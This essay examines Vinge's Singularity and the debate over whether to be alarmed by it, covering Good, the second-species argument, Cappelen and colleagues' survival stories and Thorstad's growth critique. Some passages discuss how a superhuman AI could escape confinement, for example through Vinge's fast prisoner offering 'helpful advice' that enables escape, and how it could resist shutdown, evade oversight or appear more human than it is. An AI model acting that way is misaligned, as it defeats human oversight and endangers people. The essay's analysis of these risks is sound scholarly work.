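# Reasons to be alarmed by a Singularity

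## What Vinge meant by the Singularity

The Singularity, or technological Singularity, is a hypothetical point in history when technology produces an intelligence greater than any human's and the old ways of thinking about human affairs stop working. Vernor Vinge, an American science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the word this sense in the early 1980s. He explained the idea at length in a March 1993 talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The text of the talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), opens by predicting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Much of the later argument about whether to fear a Singularity starts from that essay.

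The word comes from mathematics. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes it as a point where the graph of an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, and the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, cites Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and our ability to predict would both fail there. Vinge cared mostly about the failure of prediction, and his definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

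### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest known use of "singularity" for an event in human history appears in *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, who had died in 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and worked on the first electronic computers. Ulam recounts in one sentence a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

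That is all Ulam reported of the conversation. He gave no date for it, did not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and did not mention thinking machines in that passage. Just before that sentence, he described von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. A page later, he added that von Neumann's knowledge of history led him to forecast by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. Such an extension can break down at a singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but they suggest that, to men of their training, the metaphor may have meant a point beyond which the past is no longer a guide to the future.

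The conversation included no explanation of why progress would run away rather than merely speed up. I. J. Good supplied one. He was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave talks on intelligent machines in October 1962 and January 1963. He turned them into *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

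Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

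James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on the subject, noticed that people who quote this passage tend to drop the proviso. He argued in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the proviso, in which the machine tells people how to control it, implies that Good did not expect them to work this out themselves. People also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, which claims that the survival of mankind depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat connected this claim with the arms race, pollution and war, problems that Good thought too complex for unaided human thinking. Good expected people to fear and respect such machines and "perhaps even" to love them. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, so he may not have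 stayed so hopeful.

Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### A novelist's problem becomes a definition

Vinge seems to have arrived at the idea without Good's help. In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Mike Godwin for Reason, he said that he did not find Good's paper until probably the 1990s. He also said that he first used the word "Singularity" in this sense on a panel at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence. He told Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, that people who think about technical progress mostly run into the same problem independently.

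In January 1983 Vinge published a short opinion piece in the magazine Omni. He later described the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the key passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He complained that this had made it impossible to write a realistic story about an interstellar future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, so that the world would still make sense to the reader.

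Ten years later, Vinge developed the idea fully in the 1993 essay, describing the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress going very fast, whereas he considered the superhuman mind essential to the Singularity. Without such a mind, he thought, people would only accumulate technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, he explained that when something smarter than people drives invention, the creative push no longer comes from people, so they cannot expect to follow where it goes.

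Vinge also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had not used that word but had more or less assumed it. His hope that the machine would be docile left room for people to stay in charge, and Vinge doubted that they would.

### Four routes, and a date

Readers now tend to take the Singularity as an event in artificial intelligence, but Vinge listed four ways in which it might come about:

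- people build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity;
- the link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people, mainly through computer networks and human-computer interfaces. He suspected that this would be much easier than building a superhuman machine. Evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, so building on that brain ought to be simpler than first working out what it is and then making a machine to match it. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and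 he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer. His stranger examples included giving a developing animal embryo a high-bandwidth connection to simulated neural structures to see what kind of brain grew around it.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. Amplifying individual people would create what one of his informal reviewers called a sinister elite. Millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, and Vinge allowed that a creature built from nothing might be more benign than one built on "fang and talon". In his view, then, the danger did not come simply from the new minds being machines. Most of the later argument does concern machines, though, and the usual term for such a mind is a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance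 in nearly all intellectual work.

Vinge wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave calendar dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising this sort of thing "within thirty years" for thirty years. The dates do not cover whatever might follow from the creation of such an intelligence.

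Vinge based the forecast mostly on hardware. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's window falls just inside that range. Some participants thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, but others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if this second group was right, there might never be a Singularity. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only some time after hardware had overtaken the brain.

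Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came outside his range of dates, which is a weaker claim than a deadline. More than a dozen years after the essay, he told Reason that he stood by the dates and that the Singularity might also not happen. He died on 20 March 2024, as Popular Science reported in *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. As of December 2026, his window has four years left. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, and Elon Musk both claimed in July 2026 that the Singularity had arrived. But Altman described a single continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to the conversation Ulam reported than to Vinge's definition.

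### A faster mind and a different mind

Vinge distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster, while strong superhumanity is a different and more capable kind of mind.

Vinge introduced weak superhumanity while arguing with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and check their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a thin data link to the outside, by jailers who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner lives through a year in about half a minute of the jailers' time. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. The prisoner would need only the extra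 time, and no more insight than a clever person has.

Even so, Vinge thought that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. If it thought a million times faster than people do, those weeks would be tens of thousands of years for the mind, and he believed that any mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop long before then.

To explain strong superhumanity, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, squeezed into a short time, would ever add up to one human insight, and he clearly expected the answer to be no. The result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, because a mind's wiring sets a limit that speed cannot lift. Vinge found it hard to describe a strongly superhuman mind, but he guessed at some features. Such minds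 would communicate at rates far beyond speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and one self might grow or shrink to fit the problem.

The dog example makes it very plausible that speed alone would not turn a dog into a person, but it does not show that a mind could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Perhaps such a mind is possible, or perhaps a creature with language, writing and other people's work to build on can work out most things given enough time. Vinge took the first view, and he thought that most speculation about superintelligence went wrong by imagining only the weak kind, a human mind that runs faster. The difference also affects how much anyone can foresee, because a very fast person would still want things that other people could recognise, and nobody can say that with any confidence about a strongly superhuman mind.

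### The interview of 1995

In 1995, two years after the essay, Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, interviewed Vinge for the magazine. Kelly described a singularity as the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that could mean for a culture. In his answer, printed in *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said that many apocalyptic visions were going around and that his own was very narrow. If people ever make machines as smart as themselves, he said, it is a small leap to smarter machines, and that is the end of the human era. The closest comparison he could offer was "the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom". He used the word singularity because everything after the human era is unknowable, and did not take up Kelly's point about infinity.

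According to the article's blunter subtitle, Vinge believes that machines are about to rule people as people have ruled the animals. Vinge's own answer mentions only a rise, and much of the debate since has been about whether such a rise would lead to machines ruling people.

Later in the conversation, Kelly asked whether technology is neutral. Vinge replied that technology was close to being out of control and that human intervention constrained it less and less. He added that technology is one with history and biology, that it is probably headed somewhere, and that it is not alien to "the sweep of development and beauty and order in the universe".

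Vinge was not clearly a pessimist or an enthusiast about the Singularity. His 1993 essay named human extinction as one possible outcome, and not necessarily the scariest, but also described a golden age in which people might become their own successors. He added that for all his technological optimism, he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He later told Reason that the Singularity was perhaps "the most likely of the noncatastrophes" of the century. He was scared by how near it was, and guessed that if it had been a thousand years off, Benjamin Franklin would have seen it as the happy outcome of all human striving. Good had expressed similarly mixed feelings thirty years before the essay, when he wrote that human survival depended on a machine that people might not know how to control.

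### Three claims under one word

People who talk about the Singularity often treat three separate claims as one: that there will be minds greater than human, that there will be runaway growth, and that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. Vinge believed all three, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Greater minds could exist without any runaway growth. People might build a machine somewhat cleverer than themselves but find each further improvement harder than the last, so that the explosion never comes. (Whether improvement would slow down like this is a separate question, with its own models and evidence.) Rapid growth is also conceivable without greater minds. The conversation that Ulam recorded was only about accelerating change, and that older sense remained in use. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which the Singularity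 is the time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people.

The unforeseeable future is the hardest of the three to define. Good held a modest version of it. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. In the interview with Kelly, Vinge went much further and described a future that is "completely unknowable". He did not take this strictly, since much of the 1993 essay is about what the time after the Singularity might be like, including how bad it might be. If the future were completely unknowable, there would be no more reason to expect a bad outcome than a good one.

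*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes a post proposing a more moderate position, which seems more defensible. Simpler creatures cope with people well enough to survive, often at people's expense, while understanding very little of human life. People might likewise draw some simple conclusions about how superhuman minds would behave while understanding very little of what those minds think. Anyone arguing for alarm needs at least that much foresight, because they have to predict something about what would happen to people.

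What it says comes down to four premises. Anyone who accepts all of them has a reason to be alarmed by a Singularity, and the main replies to the alarm each reject one:

1. Machines will surpass people in the relevant capacities.
2. Those capacities decide who has control.
3. The machines' aims, or competition with the machines, would leave people badly placed.
4. Losing control would be a great loss.

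## The case for alarm from the rise of humans among animals

Vinge's comparison with the rise of humans has grown into what writers on AI risk call the second-species argument. According to this argument, people would stand to superintelligence as other animals now stand to people, and so would lose control of their future. Stated that briefly, it is more an analogy than an argument. But Vinge did give reasons for it, most of which concern why people could not avoid this outcome once they were heading toward it.

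### Vinge's reasoning

In *Technological Singularity*, another version of his symposium essay, Vinge (1993) attributed humans' lead over other animals to their ability to run "what-ifs" in their heads. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tries out solutions in the world itself, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating them. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. This argument underlies his remark that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

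Vinge thought that any decision not to build superintelligence would fail, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Anyone who forbade it would just ensure that somebody else got it first. Five years later, Vinge sketched what he called a "grim little story" about two states that both believe the first to reach superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both sides take very big chances. He thought this might be a real extinction event.

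If people can't stop the machine from being built, they might still build rules into its mind. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less able than versions without them, so competition among people would favour the more dangerous models. He offered no evidence for this trade-off, and it surely doesn't hold for every rule, since a rule against theft doesn't make an accountant worse at accounting. The trade-off matters when the rules forbid the methods most likely to win, as they plausibly would in an arms race.

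Having ruled out prevention, confinement and rules, Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, and he recalled Drexler's remark that, given all that nanotechnology could do, governments might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. For a worse possibility, he pointed to the different ways people relate to animals. A posthuman world would have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, such as running autonomous devices or handling the lower functions of a larger mind. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put a person of Vinge's day in a mental hospital. These minds might be the closest thing left to human beings, even if none were flesh and blood.

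The fate feared here is closer to that of a working animal bred for a task than to that of an animal raised for slaughter. It also depends on the machines having a use for human-like minds, whereas extinction requires only that they have no use for people and want the space people occupy.

Vinge thought that competition determines whether the Singularity comes, but that people have some influence over how it happens. "We are the initiators," he wrote. He argued that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, so people are free to set the initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile. He admitted that nobody might know which nudge was the right one.

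### Gorillas, chimpanzees and chickens

The comparison is much older than Vinge. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter titled *Darwin among the Machines*. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would depend on people for upkeep, but he still called for a war to the death against them. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control in the way Butler described in his novel *Erewhon*.

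Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart collected several recent versions of the argument in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, which he called "the gorilla problem".

In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom responded to the idea that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never switched off humanity, since they certainly had reasons to. Humans do have an off switch, he pointed out, in that they can be killed. But they also anticipate threats and plan around them, and he argued that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

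In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, in this case dominance, even if neither is hostile to the other. He concluded that the best case was probably for people to merge with the machines, which is close to Vinge's hope for intelligence amplification. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo was more careful about what the argument assumes. He wrote that AIs will eventually be better than people at the kinds of tasks by which people keep control, and that *if* AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

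The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). Its one premise is that artificial general intelligences (machines with at least human ability across the board) would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. Its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, and sometimes adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He also calls it "very far from airtight logic". With a little more time, he adds that people won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs if those AIs end up pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, but he doesn't claim here that they will.

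Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on AI, takes the word "species" nearly literally. He has said that non-biological things can be "other beings like us" (Big Technology, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*), and that people resist the idea because they want to think they are special. Lichtenberg (June 2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton thinks the new beings will soon be much smarter than people.

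Hinton says that anyone who wants to know what it's like to live under a much more intelligent species should ask a chicken. The columnist Monte Dwyer, who grew up on a poultry farm, replied in *Happy as Larry. Either way, AI will feed the chooks* (2026) that battery hens are mostly happy. He argued that farmers have an interest in keeping their hens well because only well-kept hens lay at the best rate.

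Dwyer was at least partly joking, but his point repeats Butler's idea of kindly domestication and deserves an answer. The rate of laying measures what the farmer wants from a hen, which may not be what is good for her, and the farmer is interested in her only as long as she lays. It is also far from clear what people could offer a superintelligence that it could not get more easily some other way. In Vinge's worst case, a superintelligence did have a use for something like people.

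### What the conclusion needs

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts also set out the argument in steps. Humans dominate other animals primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities. Therefore, if another "species" appears with better cognitive abilities, humans will no longer control the future, and it will lose most of its value. The final step is that AI will be such a "species".

The "therefore" covers two steps. It goes from an explanation of the past to a forecast, and then from losing control to losing most of what is valuable, with no mention of what the machines would do. The four premises listed at the end of the last section separate these steps, and the conclusion doesn't follow without all four.

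If machines never surpass people in the capacities that matter, the comparison with the rise of humans among animals does not apply, and AI is another technology with the usual range of harms.

Suppose instead that they do surpass people, but that these capacities don't decide who has control. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which is better at sums than every human being and dominates nobody. A machine might be a calculator on a grand scale, brilliant at everything people ask of it and still subject to whoever owns the building. (Whether intelligence really explains human dominance is partly a question about biology.)

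Suppose the machines could take control but had no aim or need that would harm people. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, compared this situation to the relation between people and bacteria. Vinge liked the comparison and granted that bacteria are not dominated, and that one could even argue they rule. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live somewhere quite different, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck where people live.

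The last premise, that losing control would be a great loss, is the easiest to overlook because most people take it for granted. Losing control would not be a great loss if people would be as well off under the machines' rule as under their own, or if the machines were worthy heirs. Dwyer's hens and Butler's contented servants both concern this premise. Someone who accepts the other three premises but rejects this one should expect the Singularity to end the human era, but need not be alarmed by it.

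Few people are certain of any of these premises, and their doubts compound. If someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance, supposing the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. An argument with four fairly likely premises can therefore have an unlikely conclusion. But even an unlikely conclusion can justify alarm when the loss would be permanent and would fall on everyone.

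### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and the philosophers think there are four main ways for that to happen. The table pairs each way with one of the four premises above, a pairing the paper does not make.

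| Survival story | What happens | Premise it denies | Main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten people | Machines will surpass people | Recent progress, talent and money point the other way, and millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Machines will surpass people | Each developer gains by carrying on, whatever the others do |
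| Alignment | The machines' goals keep them from destroying people | The machines' aims, or competition, would leave people badly placed | Machines and people would need the same scarce resources |
| Oversight | People detect and disable any machine that aims to destroy them | Superior capacities decide who has control | Safeguards would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years |

No story in the table denies that losing control would be a great loss. Cappelen and colleagues address that question by defining humanity as failing to survive if it goes extinct, if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They do not count what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. In some of their happier endings, machines run the world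 government while people flourish under it, or people worship the machines as some now worship gods. On a stricter standard, these are cases of disempowerment, the lasting loss of people's ability to decide their own future. Someone who cares about self-government would therefore find more to be alarmed about than their definition covers.

They agree with much of what Vinge wrote about bans. Developers are in a race, and each keeps the rewards of winning while everyone shares the risk. But they also describe ways the race could end. People might reflect and decide together that the technology is too dangerous, as they decided to end chattel slavery. Future AI systems might not want to improve themselves and might talk people out of the research. Or an accident might frighten everyone at once, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and reactor accidents made it much harder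 to build nuclear plants. However, cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, with no general ban on either, and none of the successful precedents has lasted close to a thousand years. Vinge was too sure that a ban only changes who develops the technology first, because societies have sometimes given up a useful technology, though perhaps never one with such large potential rewards for whoever kept it.

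Work that prevents a warning accident can also prevent the alarm that would have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues think safety researchers should plan how to make use of the accidents that occur, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since the harm is real and one accident may do little to bring a ban closer.

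Their doubts about oversight depend heavily on their time frame of a few thousand years, over which small risks accumulate. For illustration, if safeguards had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years would be about 63 percent. They also suspect that developers could gain a lot more power by giving up a little control, and would eventually give in to the temptation. Vinge had made nearly the same point about rules, but their version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that every effective rule would cripple the machine.

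To estimate the chance of destruction, they treat the stories as four layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If *s* is the chance that a layer holds, then

P(destruction) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each layer 10 percent gets about 66 percent, and a strong optimist who gives each 90 percent gets one in ten thousand. Someone with more faith in alignment than in the other layers, who gives them 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent in the order of the table, gets 21.6 percent. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer between 5 and 25 percent, the paper reports a range of roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the low end should be about 32 percent, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

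Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. Their formula supports this less strongly than they suggest. An optimist who gives each story a three-in-four chance, which isn't wildly confident, ends up with a risk of about 0.4 percent. The result also depends on how one divides up the stories. If someone splits alignment into two layers, one in which the machines are fond of people and one in which they ignore them, and gives each 50 percent out of habit, the 6.25 percent falls to about 3 percent although nothing in the world has changed. The method is useful for working out what a person's separate opinions imply, but not for deciding what those opinions should be.

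The argument is mainly useful for shifting the burden of proof. Stories about machines destroying humanity are speculative, but people who expect to survive also have a story about the future, usually an unspoken one, and Cappelen and colleagues ask them to state it.

### Alarm about the unknowable

If the future were as unknowable as Vinge told Kelly it was, there would be no more reason for alarm than for hope. It would also make no sense to ask, as Vinge did in the abstract of his 1993 talk, whether people could guide events so as to survive, because nobody can steer towards better outcomes without some idea of which actions lead to them.

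In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify this. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

Vinge noted that most people he talked to doubted that machines would ever match human minds, whereas these critics mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Bostrom and others argued that people could understand such minds. Hanson reasoned that a creature with human-level cognition could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for people who might otherwise have thought hard about the future.

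Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but defended only the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had even begun to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while a far more complicated set of unconscious processes supplied extraordinarily good intuition. People can imagine such a mind fairly well, since much of their own thinking is unconscious too. He also said that if the change came slowly, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

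That mostly satisfied Hanson, who moved on to timing. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, and that Vinge's radical claim was that this would happen within a few years. In his closing message, Vinge wrote that his two basic claims left the form of the posthuman environment "not at all specified". Hanson gave up in a message that another subscriber, Lorrey (1998), quoted the same day. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote, and he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

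Hanson's complaint seems fair, and it bears on alarm because "big changes" could be good or bad. Vinge never quite settled the matter either. His lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), describe what lies beyond the Singularity only as less knowable than before, and call the rise of humankind "perhaps" the closest analogy. He was firmer again in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. There he said he believed more strongly than most people that we cannot see beyond the Singularity, and that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. In the same answer, he said that what humanity does clearly matters to the outcome, especially if the transition takes years.

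Vinge's milder claim weakens detailed forecasts the most, his humanlike signal processors as much as his golden age. It weakens the claim that control would pass to the machines much less, because that claim concerns only the start of the change. In one respect ignorance even strengthens that claim, since people who cannot understand what is happening around them are in a poor position to direct it.

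Our ignorance of superhuman minds most weakens the case for alarm at its premise about the machines' aims. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so most large changes to the Earth would be bad for them, and we can know this without knowing anything about superhuman minds. But this is a reason for alarm only if the machines would make such changes without regard for people, and we can't know whether they would if their minds are unknowable.

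### What the comparison can establish

The rise of humans shows that one kind of creature can come to decide what happens to all the others without ever planning to. It also shows that superior strength doesn't protect the others, since gorillas are stronger than humans but their fate still depends on what humans do. So nobody can dismiss the argument by saying that such things don't happen. The comparison is a reasonable basis for asking anyone who thinks people would be safe in a Singularity to name a relevant difference between the two cases.

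The rise of humans is not enough to estimate how probable a machine takeover is. It is a single case, and people know about it because they are its winners. Nobody has a list of cases in which a cleverer species appeared, showing how often it took over and how often it left the others alone. Even if such a list existed, a machine built in a data centre would be very different from the species on it. Showing that a takeover is probable, and not just possible, requires evidence about each of the argument's premises. The comparison with gorillas provides a little evidence about whether mental capacities bring control, and almost none about what machines will aim at.

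The most obvious difference is that gorillas did not design people. They could not choose what humans would want, test early versions, or stop the process. Carlsmith grants this while discussing the related comparison with aliens on their way to Earth: "we get to build the aliens in question". If designers can choose a machine's goals and check that they have succeeded, the comparison is much weaker, because the gorillas' trouble was that people had goals that took no account of gorillas.

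How reassuring this is depends on who designs the AI and for what purpose. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI companies want artificial workers that will promote the success of the firms employing them, and those firms are already in conflict with one another. Even an AI that does exactly what its designer intended may therefore work against other people.

Designers may also misjudge what they have built. Carlsmith gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said that Treadwell had acted as if he were working with "people wearing bear costumes". Carlsmith expects the reverse with AI, something alien in a human costume. People train these systems to seem human, and the systems may have their own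 reasons to seem more human than they are. People may therefore find it harder to recognize an AI as alien than a gorilla does a human.

Carlsmith objects more broadly that the story of rival species leaves out wonder, curiosity and the possibility of fellowship. He compares Treadwell with Craig Foster, a filmmaker who patiently befriended an octopus off South Africa, and wishes that people could approach new minds in Foster's spirit. But he notes that Foster had relatively little to fear because he was stronger than the octopus.

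Design also brings a new source of conflict, because people intend to control their machines, whereas gorillas never tried to control early humans. Cappelen and colleagues think that even a machine indifferent to humanity might resist people simply because they try to control it.

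## The view that no runaway growth in intelligence is coming

Good reasoned that the first ultraintelligent machine would lead directly to an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that this inference depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders have never properly supported. Unlike many sceptics, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that the growth others expect would follow.

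He rejects the idea that machines will quickly leave people as far behind as people have left mice, but he doesn't quite reject the premise that they will surpass people.

### What the hypothesis has to claim

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that machines will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum intelligence at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

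Exponential growth takes a long time to produce a very large increase in intelligence. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most defenders of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date.

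Runaway growth does happen, but it tends to stop. Thorstad's example is the human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would produce an infinite population by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that people who expect a singularity have to show that machine intelligence will keep growing fast through many tenfold increases, not just that it is growing fast now.

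Thorstad calls the eventual effect on population "relatively modest". That description is strange from the standpoint of the second-species argument, because a sevenfold rise in human numbers had more than modest effects on other animals. Growth that falls far short of infinity can still change which group has power over the others.

### One equation with very different futures

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. Once the machine does most of its own design work, effort should rise with its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then proportional to *I*. If every gain makes the next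 one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, growth is proportional to *I*². And if recalcitrance rises as the square root of *I*, growth is proportional only to the square root of *I*. A single equation covers all of these:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵖ

The constant *k* sets the initial growth rate, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly intelligence affects its own growth. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 1/18 per month.

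| *p* | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 months | 16 months | just under 18 months |
| 1.1 | 12.1 months | 37 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 12.5 months | 41 months | 124 months |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 47 months | 179 months |
| 0.5 | 14.9 months | 78 months | about 1,100 months |

With *p* = 2, the equation reaches infinity at 18 months, where it no longer describes anything. Bostrom's slightly different equation reaches infinity at the same point, but Thorstad says its first doubling takes 7.5 months. With *p* = 0.5, the thousandfold gain takes about 92 years.

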